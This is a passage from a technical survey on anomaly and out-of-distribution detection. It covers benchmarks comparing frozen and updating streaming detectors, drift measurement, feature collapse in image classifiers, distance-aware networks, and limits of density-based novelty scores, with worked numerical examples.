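Like STORM, IDK-S lets every record into its window, so it adapts to a new normal without having to recognize it first. However, a large enough group of anomalies could also form its own spheres. Adapting still takes time, and all six detectors that Xu and colleagues tested did much worse for a while after each abrupt change in INSECTS. In *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) found that detectors that never update were usually more accurate on real time series than those that do.

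## Whether streaming detectors should keep updating

A detector that updates its reference set can follow a changing stream, but it can also start to treat a fault as normal. StrAD, a benchmark that Parrino and colleagues presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026, uses real data to test whether updating is worth that risk.

### Static, frozen and updating detectors

StrAD groups detectors by the data they can use to score a reading. A static detector has the whole series, including later readings, so it suits the analysis of old records but can't raise a live alarm. A frozen detector trains on a first batch of data and then never changes. It scores each new reading using the last few readings and what it learned from that batch. An updating detector also starts from a first batch, but it can change its model after every score. Parrino and colleagues call frozen detectors "online"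 and updating ones "streaming", although both can run on a stream. An engineer can turn many static detectors into frozen ones by fitting them to the first batch, without changing the algorithm.

Parrino and colleagues used 200 real series from 17 datasets, including heart recordings, spacecraft telemetry and server measurements. They tuned the updating detectors on 20 series and ran the tests on the other 180. They ran 19 detectors in static and frozen form, and compared the frozen versions with 10 updating detectors, including MemStream, half-space trees and random cut forests. The first batch has no labels and may contain anomalies. The main measure is AUC-PR.

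### Measuring drift between batches

To find series with strong drift, Parrino and colleagues cut each series into batches as long as its first batch and compared every pair of batches, one column at a time. They sorted the readings into bins, which gives the share of readings in each bin, P for one batch and Q for the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both with their average, A = (P + Q)/2:

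JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, A) + ½ KL(Q, A)

KL(P, A) = the sum over all bins of P(bin) × log[P(bin) / A(bin)]

Suppose 75% of the readings in batch P fall in a "low" bin and 25% in a "high" bin, and the shares are reversed in batch Q. The average, A, has 50% in each bin. With logarithms to base 2, KL(P, A) = 0.75 × log(1.5) + 0.25 × log(0.5) = 0.439 − 0.25 = 0.189. KL(Q, A) is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is 0.189. Identical batches have a divergence of 0. If one batch were all low and the other all high, the divergence would be 1, the maximum (or 0.69 with natural logarithms). Comparing each batch with the average keeps the divergence finite when a bin is empty in one of the batches.

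For each pair of batches, Parrino and colleagues kept the largest divergence in any column. They ranked the series by each one's highest value and selected the top 75. All 75 reached at least 0.65, while an artificial series in which only the noise increased reached about 0.3.

This method can miss drift in some series and overstate its importance in others. It ignores the order of readings within a batch, so it may find no drift when a machine starts running the same cycle twice as fast. It selects a series even if only one column drifts, and in ten of the twelve datasets with selected series, fewer than a quarter of the columns drifted. The calculation also appears to include anomalous readings, so it could count a long fault as drift.

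### Frozen detectors were more accurate

Frozen detectors had a 64% higher average AUC-PR than updating ones. To check whether this depended on a large first batch, Parrino and colleagues shortened it on the 142 series where it was long enough:

| Share of first batch used | Frozen: mean AUC-PR | Updating: mean AUC-PR | Lead of frozen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.171 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.274 | 0.185 | 49% |
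| 50% | 0.270 | 0.184 | 47% |

About half of the narrowing came from the updating detectors, which did slightly better when given less initial data. Neither group did well in absolute terms.

Only one updating detector, SWKNN, ranked in the top half of the 29, and seven of the bottom ten were updating detectors. SWKNN scores a reading by its distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in a sliding window of recent readings. The best frozen detector, a convolutional network that predicts the next reading and uses its error as the score, significantly outperformed SWKNN. But on series with only isolated point anomalies, the four best updating detectors and the four best frozen ones did not differ significantly.

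Drift reduced the frozen detectors' lead over the updating ones but didn't reverse it. Seven of the ten updating detectors lost less accuracy on the drifting series than about 70% of the frozen ones, although a detector that starts with a low AUC-PR can't lose as much. Among the four best of each kind, there was almost no gap when the data changed abruptly, periodically or without a clear pattern. When the data drifted continuously, the frozen detectors still led, but by half as much as on series without drift. Parrino and colleagues suggest that the networks among these frozen detectors had learned the shape of the signal, which can stay recognizable while its level slowly changes.

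Updating detectors were the fastest, which matters for something like a busy network link. The convolutional network scored an average of 770 readings per second, enough for a vibration sensor that takes 500 per second but not one that takes 800. However, frozen detectors' time per reading varied about ten times less, because they never stop to update.

### How similar anomalies hide one another

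Average accuracy across all 19 detectors was similar for the static and frozen versions. But nearest-neighbour detectors, including the local outlier factor, improved when frozen, even though they had less data.

Repeated faults in a series lower one another's scores, just as identical faults in a table do. Suppose the same fault occurs 30 times in a series, and a detector uses the distance to the 20th nearest neighbour. If the detector compares each fault with the whole series, every fault scores close to zero. If it compares a later fault only with the first batch, and that batch contains just two of the faults, the 20th neighbour is a normal stretch and the score is high. Freezing the reference set after the first batch therefore helps as long as the fault is rare in that batch.

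Freezing made some other detectors worse. The isolation forest lost accuracy, probably because its picture of normal data went out of date.

### Testing the explanations

Parrino and colleagues argue that most updating detectors look for single strange readings (point anomalies), while many real anomalies are sequences of readings. The result on point anomalies supports this, but it comes from a smaller set of series, where a real difference is harder to detect.

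Updating can also cause the problem directly, because a long anomaly fills the reference set. In StrAD, SWKNN used a window of 64 readings and k = 40. If a fault produces 100 nearly identical readings, the first 40 score high. By the 41st, the window contains 40 earlier fault readings, so the distance to the 40th neighbour is small and the alarm stops. When the fault ends, the window contains only fault readings, so the first 40 normal readings set off false alarms.

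*A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (Ntroumpogiannis, Giannoulis and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in recordings of data-processing software that was deliberately disturbed. When an anomaly lasted more than 40 windows, the detectors adjusted to it, then flagged normal readings once the software recovered. Six of the ten updating detectors had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on all five series, which may partly reflect how the test was run. Half-space trees scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on four of the series. A version that forgets old records did slightly better on all five, so forgetting is not always harmful.

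Parrino and colleagues also suggest that updating detectors are too simple, because updating them must take little computation. This may help explain the convolutional network's lead, but a plain nearest-neighbour detector, which has no trained network, was among the four best frozen methods and so ranked ahead of nine of the ten updating detectors.

The settings may also have affected the results. Each updating detector had to use the same settings for every series, whereas MemStream's developers had tuned it separately for each dataset. MemStream ran with a memory of 32 entries and an update threshold of 0.001, the lowest values available. At that threshold, only records almost identical to a stored one can enter the memory, so this version of MemStream may hardly have updated.

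StrAD doesn't run the same detector with updates on and off, so its results don't show how much of the gap is due to updating. MemStream includes that comparison, and updating helped on KDD99.

### Why earlier papers favoured updating

Earlier studies used different data. Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues found that updating detectors performed almost as well as ones fitted to the whole dataset on 24 real tables. But they had shuffled the rows, spread the anomalies evenly and scored each window of 128 rows separately. This left no drift or long anomalies, so a window of recent rows was a small random sample of the table, and an anomaly was unlikely to fill it.

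*Revisiting Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2024) concludes that timely updates are enough to handle drift. It refitted four ordinary detectors, including the local outlier factor and the isolation forest, on a sliding window. On 74 altered real datasets, they had a higher average AUROC than nine detectors designed for streams, including MemStream. The streams switched from one class of data to another, which should make a frozen detector's reference set useless, but the study didn't test a frozen detector. In the numeric datasets, the anomalies were single rows with half their values moved outside the normal range. The refitted detectors also compared each row with the rows that came after it, so a live version would have to delay its alarms.

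The same study points out that measures such as AUROC can be unfair to updating detectors, because they rank all the scores in a series together even though those scores come from a succession of different models. On one artificial stream, half-space trees had an average AUROC of 0.97 within separate segments but 0.90 over the whole stream. This effect may account for some of the gap in StrAD. Still, an operator who uses one threshold throughout would face the same problem.

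In *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (2025), a random forest trained once performed poorly when network traffic changed, while one that kept updating held its F1 score well above 0.90. But random forests learn from labelled examples, so the updating forest could learn what new attacks looked like. The detectors in StrAD get no labels, so they can't tell a new attack from a new kind of normal traffic without some other rule.

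### Telling drift from a fault

A streaming detector could accept a new pattern only if it keeps recurring. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, describe a detector, AnDri, that stores typical stretches of a series as normal patterns and treats a pattern as active while enough recent stretches resemble it. A stretch's anomaly score is its distance to the closest active pattern, or the maximum score if no pattern is active. In that case, AnDri also looks for a cluster among the recent stretches and adds it as a new pattern if it is large enough and differs from the stored ones.

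This helps with the machine room that is normally at 18 degrees in winter and 26 in summer. In July, AnDri keeps the winter pattern stored but inactive, so a sudden drop to 18 degrees gets a high anomaly score. When winter comes, AnDri can reactivate the pattern without relearning it. But if a fault keeps the cooling on for long enough in July, the winter pattern also becomes active and the alarm stops.

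On four single-column datasets, AnDri's AUROC was 0.77 to 0.96, which was 0.04 to 0.21 above the best of six competitors on each. On two datasets with many columns, it was level with the best competitor or slightly behind. At a rainy weather station, a low minimum cluster size caused AnDri to classify short bursts of abnormal rain as normal. A new pattern also causes false alarms until it becomes active. Waiting for a few more readings before reporting an anomaly can prevent some of these, but it delays the warning.

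*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) measures change over a whole window of recent readings instead. The method describes normal data as several Gaussian clusters, or regimes, and calculates the share of readings in the window whose Mahalanobis distance from every regime exceeds a limit. This limit has to grow with the number of columns. With 64 columns, a normal reading typically lies about √64 = 8 from the centre of its regime, so the customary limit of 3 rejects nearly every reading. Asadi uses 9.7, which only 1% of readings from a Gaussian regime would exceed. On a table of handwritten digits with 64 columns, this raised the AUROC for detecting changed windows from 0.50 to 0.89.

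Asadi notes that the measure misses changes in how often known regimes occur. If a pump that usually runs slowly 10% of the time starts doing so half the time, every reading still fits a known regime. When the share of readings that fit no known regime does rise, the cause could be either a fault or a new normal.

That ambiguity is a practical problem in a steel mill, where a new product changes the sensor readings much as a failing part does. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, leave an operator to decide which has happened. Their system, which they demonstrate on simulated mill data, detects the change and adapts, then shows how much each sensor contributes to the detector's output before and after. In their example of a worn bearing, one motor current's contribution drops below zero,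 which prompts the operator to check the raw signal and the record of past repairs before deciding whether to stop the mill.

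## When a new class lies close to the training data

A detector that compares feature vectors can miss a new class, because a network can compute almost the same features for it as for a familiar one. Li and colleagues argue that having a distant feature vector is not the same as being out-of-distribution, and they built a small example to illustrate this. They trained a ResNet-18 on three classes of CIFAR-10 photographs (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, a plot of the features showed the dogs almost entirely on top of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

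### Why training doesn't separate dogs from cats

A network trained to tell cats from airplanes and trucks can rely on fur, ears and legs, which dogs also have. Learning what separates cats from dogs would not improve its answer on any training image. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) use a linear model to explain how such training removes the difference between cats and dogs.

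Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe each picture. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for trucks, while the second varies around 0 in the same way for both. Dogs have x₁ = 1, like cats, but their x₂ is around 3. The network computes one feature, z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and training looks for the weights that minimize

classification loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term is weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. Since x₂ carries no information about the label, a nonzero a₂ can't lower the first term and always raises the second. The best choice is a₂ = 0, which gives a dog the same feature as a cat, so no distance calculated from z can tell them apart.

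van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, call this problem feature collapse. It is usually only partial in real networks, but it can go a long way. Yang, Kar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on eight narrow datasets such as satellite images and pictures of food. On six of them, the features effectively varied in only about as many directions as there were classes.

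Pulling each class into a tighter cluster may make detection slightly worse. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a penalty that draws each image's features towards the centre of its class. The penalty improved the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered its average AUROC on unfamiliar images from 0.948 to 0.937. The difference is small and comes from a small study, which also trained its final scoring step on some images of house numbers and tested it on others.

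### Indistinguishable features and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues also studied four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers. They tested the networks on unfamiliar images from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. They split the errors of Mahalanobis distance into two main parts.

To measure the first part, they trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images and tested it on other images from the same collections. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no unfamiliar images to learn from. If the oracle's AUROC is 0.9, they attribute the missing 0.1 to indistinguishable features, meaning the network didn't compute anything that separates those images.

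The second part comes from irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance. To measure this effect, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. Doing so raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

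A calculation shows how large the effect of irrelevant features can be. Suppose familiar images have 1,000 independent features with standard deviation 1, and a new class differs only by a shift of 3 in the first feature. These are the approximate AUROCs for three detectors:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance over all 1,000 features | 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis distance over the first feature only | 0.97 |
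| Linear classifier that knows the direction of the shift | 0.98 |

The network separates the new class well, but the ordinary detector does little better than guessing. If the next new class is shifted in the second feature instead, a detector that uses only the first feature will have an AUROC of 0.5.

The same thing happened with real images. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but it gave the vision transformers negligible or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

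### Whether the remaining error is irreducible

Li and colleagues say that no method using the same features can reduce the error from indistinguishable features. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because its oracle is a linear classifier. Suppose a network has one feature, with half the familiar images at −1, half at 1, and all the unfamiliar images at 0. A linear oracle can only rank images from low to high or from high to low, so its AUROC is 0.5. The nearest-neighbour distance, which requires no unfamiliar images for training, is 0 for every familiar image and 1 for every unfamiliar one, so its AUROC is 1.

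The error is irreducible only to the extent that the two groups' feature distributions overlap. A flexible nonlinear classifier trained on both groups would give a better estimate of that overlap. The dog experiment does not settle how much the features overlap either, since the plot shows only two directions and the AUROC of 0.537 was computed with only one distance. Even if the final features overlapped completely, the groups might still differ in an earlier layer, before the network discards the difference.

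The linear oracle is still a useful reference point, because a linear classifier can be very flexible when it has hundreds or thousands of features. In a comparison of 12 networks on ImageNet-OOD, the best of six standard detectors scored below the oracle. The detectors therefore missed differences that a linear classifier could use, even if a nonlinear one might find more.

Balachandran (2026) independently measured a similar gap in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier trained on features from both datasets reached an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of Mahalanobis distance and neighbour distance reached 0.635 on the same features. A vision transformer tested on the same pair did not fail as severely, so the gap depends on the network.

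Balachandran also proves that, if a new class has the same covariance as the familiar data, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on how far the class is shifted but not on the direction. The distance is calculated without any examples of the new class, so it can't give extra weight to the direction in which that class differs.

A low AUROC can also come from a mistake in the benchmark. In a test on scanned documents, Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector that was supposed to flag memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos and the reference set contained them. Removing memos from both the training data and the reference set, then retraining, raised the AUROC to 0.911. The AUROC for plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937, and it was between 0.862 and 0.914 when résumés, forms or scientific documents were left out instead. A new class from the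 same source can therefore be easy to detect. But when newsgroup posts about Mac hardware were left out, no distance score had an AUROC above 0.60.

### Networks trained on a single kind of image

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a network trained on one narrow domain, such as microscope images of tissue, can fail to flag even images from entirely different domains as new. Every training image is a tissue image, so features that identify an image as tissue don't help predict which type of tissue it is.

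Their proof uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. They treat training as minimizing

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where x is the image, z its feature vector, y its label, and β sets how much predicting the label matters. The first term penalizes storing information about the image, and the second rewards information about the label. If the domain information is independent of everything that determines the label, storing it raises the first term and gains nothing in the second. The best z therefore contains none of it.

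Real training doesn't minimize this formula exactly, so the theorem describes an ideal case. The detection results in the experiments are also only indirect evidence of how much domain information the features contain. A poor result could mean either that the features contain little of it or that the detector uses it badly.

The proposed remedy is a domain filter that measures the distance from a new image to its 50th-nearest neighbour among the training images. It uses features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a broad range of images and not trained further on the narrow task. The threshold accepts 99% of training images. Images beyond it count as unfamiliar, and the rest go to a second detector that uses the task-trained network's features.

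The next table gives the average FPR95 across ten datasets for a fine-tuned ResNet-50. FPR95 appears to be the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as novel, as in the group's 2026 paper.

| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| k-th neighbour, trained network | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis, trained network | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| k-th neighbour, DINOv2 alone | 79.7% | 0.9% |
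| Filter, then k-th neighbour | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| Filter, then Mahalanobis | 60.0% | 11.8% |

The filter greatly improves detection of images from other domains but barely helps detect new classes within the training domain. This makes sense because images of a held-out tissue type still resemble the tissue images in the training data. DINOv2 alone is the worst detector of new classes, although it detects images from other domains almost perfectly.

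The filter can also fail when the training set is too varied. One dataset of rock photographs included a marble countertop, and accepting 99% of the training images required a threshold so high that FPR95 on other domains was still 52.5%. Lowering the accepted share to 98% reduced FPR95 to 27.9%.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, the same group tried to repair the network itself by giving it a second task during training. The network learns to predict DINOv2's features with the directions that separate the known classes removed. This encourages it to keep information that it could discard if trained on labels alone. After training, the network runs without DINOv2. Across eight datasets, the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% for new classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues describe detecting new classes as a largely unsolved problem.

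### What richer pretraining adds

Training on more varied data should preserve more of the useful differences that narrow training may discard, and Li and colleagues agree that it helps. On ImageNet-OOD, a detector based on the network's largest class output wrongly accepted 80.4% of unfamiliar images with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but 44.8% with ViT-G/14, the largest DINOv2 network. The linear oracle for ViT-G/14 still had an error of more than 5%, and irrelevant features accounted for much of the gap between the best detector and the oracle.

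Some of the improvement from pretraining may come from having seen the supposedly new classes. Among 54 networks, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken. These networks had already seen the images during pretraining, although the images were new to the final 1,000-class task. The higher scores are still relevant to an operator whose new classes also appear in the pretraining data, but they are weaker evidence of how well the networks would detect objects that no large image collection contains.

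Even with good features, the choice of distance matters. Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues studied problems such as recognizing new bird species using features from pretrained networks in *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio* (2024). They argue that nearest-neighbour distance ignores the local shape of the data. Suppose the stored images lie along a line at (0, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and so on. New images at (3, 0) and (2, 1) are both 1 away from their nearest neighbour, but only the first lies on the line.

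The method finds the input's nearest stored neighbour, then uses that neighbour's neighbours to estimate how much each feature normally varies there. In the example, the horizontal feature varies and the vertical one doesn't, so (2, 1) gets a much higher anomaly score. The method then compares the result with a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, which reduces the influence of features such as brightness. It did considerably better than plain neighbour distance on fine-grained image tasks, without labels or further training. It can't detect differences that the pretrained features don't capture.

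### Networks built to preserve distance

Another approach is to stop the network from moving distant inputs together. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced SNGP, a method that adds two things to an ordinary network. One is an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The other is a constraint on the earlier layers:

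L₁ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x − x′‖

Here h(x) is the feature vector of input x, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents two different inputs from getting the same features. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features.

SNGP uses networks made of residual blocks, each of which adds a learned change g(x) to its input x, so that h(x) = x + g(x). During training, it limits the size of the weights in g through spectral normalization. Suppose the changes for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. Then one block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α.

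The guarantee weakens quickly as the network gets deeper. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025), which applies the method to industrial equipment, gives limits of (1 − α) and (1 + α) raised to the number of blocks. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, two inputs that are 1 apart could have features from 0.001 to 58 apart. The features will differ, but they can be too close for a detector to separate.

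The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similarity to stored examples. In the simplest case, with one stored example and no noise, its uncertainty at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. An ordinary classifier can still be very confident far from all the training data.

Liu and colleagues report that SNGP, which uses only one network, was competitive with an ensemble of several networks at detecting unfamiliar images and requests outside a chatbot's range. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show more clearly what preserving distance might achieve. They trained Gaussian-process models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. One model had an AUROC of 0.498 without a distance-preserving constraint and 0.959 with it, and another rose from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the constrained models also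 used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain.

House numbers are also far from the training data. For the dogs, it matters most which distance the network should preserve. Liu and colleagues assume that distance between inputs is meaningful, but for photographs, spectral normalization works with distances between pixel values. A white cat can be closer in pixel values to a dog than to other cats, so preserving pixel distance keeps information in the features but doesn't by itself put dogs far from cats.

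A model's uncertainty far from its training data also depends on its output layer. Li and colleagues object that uncertainty about a model's parameters shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. van Amersfoort and colleagues found this problem in SNGP's approximation to a Gaussian process, which was very uncertain away from the data after 1,000 training examples but confident there after a million. Their own model, DUE, stayed uncertain because it approximates the Gaussian process differently. The objection applies to some distance-aware models but not all.

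In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) independently tested several methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass through a network. The methods detected out-of-distribution inputs well, but their uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated when familiar images gradually changed, so they did not reliably indicate how often the model was wrong.

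### Why estimating density doesn't settle the matter

Ranking inputs by neighbour distance is roughly the same as ranking them by estimated density. A better density model may not solve the problem, even if it is trained on whole images instead of a classifier's features, because generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data, can give foreign images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Li and colleagues cite Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, for this result.

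A Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet often reconstructed noisy pictures from the Textures dataset accurately, although it had never trained on them. Its reconstruction error was therefore a very poor signal that the pictures were unfamiliar. The error was a better signal for pictures from iNaturalist.

Le Lan and Dinh pointed out in 2021 that even a perfect density model has a problem, because density depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose an engineer records wind speed x as a share of its maximum, and normal speeds have density 2x between 0 and 1. A speed of 0.1 then has density 0.2 and a speed of 0.9 has density 1.8, so the low speed looks more unusual.

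Now suppose the engineer records wind power instead, which is proportional to the cube of the speed. The density of y = x³ is the old density divided by the rate at which y changes with x:

2x / (3x²) = 2 / (3x)

The same two moments now have densities of 6.7 and 0.74, so the high speed looks more unusual. The wind hasn't changed and both density models are exact, but the ranking has reversed.

A ratio of two densities avoids this problem. Changing coordinates divides the density of familiar inputs, p_in, and the density of unfamiliar inputs, p_out, by the same number, so p_out/p_in doesn't change. The Bayes-optimal rule for image features also depends on this ratio, but the operator of an anomaly detector usually doesn't know p_out.

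Li and colleagues illustrate why this matters with familiar readings from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unfamiliar readings come from the same distribution moved to mean 2. The ratio is then

p_out(x) / p_in(x) = exp(2x − 2)

This rises with x, so the best score is simply the reading itself. The true density of familiar readings gives a different ranking, because it treats −3 and 3 as equally unusual. The following AUROCs also include the case where the unfamiliar readings have mean −2 instead:

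| Anomaly score | Unfamiliar mean 2 | Unfamiliar mean −2 |
|---|---|---|
| The reading, x | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Low density, or distance from 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The best detector for one alternative performs very badly on the other. A density model can even become a better detector by fitting familiar data badly. If it wrongly places the familiar mean far below zero, it ranks higher readings as more anomalous, which is ideal when the unfamiliar mean is 2. Li and colleagues saw something similar with ImageNet features. As they replaced the measured covariance in Mahalanobis distance with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted familiar images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

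Density still reaches 0.86 whether faults raise or lower the reading, so it is a sensible choice for an operator who has no idea which to expect. But the example shows that a more accurate model of normal data is not necessarily a better detector.

A density model may also learn distinctions that don't matter. Suppose the familiar images are half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 equally common dog breeds and 10 equally common cat breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed a probability 100 times lower than each cat breed. If the purpose is to detect other animals, dogs and cats should count as equally normal.

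Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend likelihood ratios as the principled approach and propose a framework that unifies methods that use a stand-in for the unfamiliar distribution. In relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, the stand-in is the Gaussian fitted without class labels. The ratio's usefulness depends on how well the stand-in represents unfamiliar inputs, so the designer still has to guess what those inputs will look like.

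Training on real examples of unfamiliar inputs has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unfamiliar" class of cups and skyscrapers. It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups. But it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes than to the unfamiliar examples.

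## When a distant input is already determined by the training data

A new class can lie close to the training data, as the dogs did among the cats. An input can also lie far from every training example even though those examples determine its answer. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Exactness at Inference* with a function simple enough to check by hand.

Models were trained to compute sin(x² + y²) from the coordinates x and y. The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter circle, at radius 1 to 2.2 from the origin. The queries all lay outside the training region, in the same quarter at radius 2.2 to 4.

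### Two queries outside the training region

The function depends only on u = x² + y², the square of the radius. The training points cover values of u from 1 to 4.84. Sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so anyone who knows this can subtract 2π from u without changing the answer. If the result falls between 1 and 4.84, the training data already contain the answer.

| Radius of query | Distance from training region | u | u − 2π | Covered by training data? |
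|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 5.76 | −0.52 | no |
| 2.8 | 0.6 | 7.84 | 1.56 | yes |

The query at radius 2.8 has the same answer as a training point at radius 1.25, even though it is three times as far from the training region as the query at radius 2.4. No shift by a multiple of 2π brings the query at 2.4 into the training range.

The determined queries lie in two bands, at radii of 2.70 to 3.34 and 3.68 to 4. These bands cover 56.2% of the query area, and Rocha and colleagues found that 56.3% of the queries in their sample were determined. On average, the determined queries were 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the others. A random determined query was farther away than a random undetermined one 69% of the time, so a distance alarm meant to flag the undetermined queries would have an AUROC of only 0.31.

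How far below 0.5 the AUROC falls depends on where the queries stop. The bands alternate, starting with an undetermined band next to the training region and ending with a determined one. If the queries had stopped at radius 3.68, just before the last determined band, the AUROC would have been 0.5. It would also approach 0.5 over a much wider range, but no stopping point would make distance better than guessing.

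### Determined by which law?

The 56.3% figure is based only on knowing that the function repeats. With no rule at all, the training data determine none of the queries. Sine also has a symmetry, sin(u) = sin(π − u). This rule turns 5.76 into −2.62, and adding 2π gives 3.67, which is inside the training range. With both rules, the training data therefore determine the query at radius 2.4. They also determine every other query, because the training range includes a half-period in which sine takes all its possible values.

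The data cover only 0.61 of a period, so they can't prove that the function repeats. A curve that followed sine up to u = 4.84 and then continued in a straight line would fit them equally well. Rocha and colleagues found the law by searching through formulas built from a fixed list of operations that included sine. The search recovered sin(x² + y²) exactly, and the only error on the determined queries was from rounding, about 10⁻¹⁶.

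Without sine in the list, the best formula fitted the training data visibly worse, with a residual of 0.022 instead of nearly zero. A poor fit can therefore reveal that the formula is wrong, but noise in measurements from a real machine makes a slightly wrong formula harder to recognize.

### Why the alarm was right for the neural networks

Rocha and colleagues also tested an ensemble of six neural networks. Its error was 4.43 on the determined queries and 4.21 on the others. The function always lies between −1 and 1, so always predicting 0 would never be off by more than 1. The ensemble was therefore too inaccurate to rely on for either group of queries.

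The paper calls a distance alarm on the determined queries a false abstention, because the training data already provide the answer. That is fair for a system that can use the periodic law, but the networks couldn't use it, so it was correct to reject both groups of queries.

The usual kind of network fails here because it approximates a curve with flat pieces and extends the outermost piece in a straight line forever. Networks built from sine functions had a suitable building block and fitted the training points much more closely, but training still did not find the right formula, and their error at unseen radii was 1.10 to 1.31.

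An input is undetermined by the data if the training examples and the known laws are not enough to settle its answer. It is beyond a particular model if that model can't answer it reliably. The query at radius 2.8 is determined by the data but beyond the networks. An engineer deciding whether to collect more data may care whether the input is undetermined, while an alarm for a particular model should be based on whether the input is beyond that model.

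Distance doesn't establish the second property either, since a model can handle large changes in one direction and fail in another. In a further experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained networks on a function that depends only on a point's radius, and gave them only that radius as input. The networks' error was 0.049 on familiar points and 0.046 at unseen angles, but 4.88 at unseen radii. An alarm based on the distance between coordinates would have needlessly rejected points at unseen angles.

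*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines novelty relative to one model in a more practical setting. It calls an input "out-of-model-scope" when the network's internal features lack the content its prediction normally relies on. An image can be out of scope even if it looks ordinary and produces a confident output.

### Equal distances, unequal accuracy

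Researchers have to measure how well distance predicts a real model's errors, and the results vary, as they did for failure detection in robots. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 on versions of the test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. They measured each corrupted set's distance from the training set using Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of feature vectors.

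Two corrupted sets were at almost equal distances, 223.36 and 224.04, but accuracy was 61.06% on the first and 46.99% on the second. A second measure of distance gave a similar result, with accuracy of 66.53% on one set and 47.73% on another that was less than 1% farther away.

The earlier example with two features, one separating cats from dogs and one reflecting lighting, suggests how this can happen. Shifting every picture by 5 units gives the same Fréchet distance whether the shift is in the lighting feature or towards the dog side. The lighting shift doesn't change the classifier's answers, but the shift towards the dog side moves 84% of the cats across the boundary and lowers overall accuracy to about 58%.

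Xie and colleagues predicted accuracy better when they ignored the training data. They grouped the test images by predicted class and measured the distances between the groups' mean features. Across the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, this score explained 97% of the variation in accuracy.

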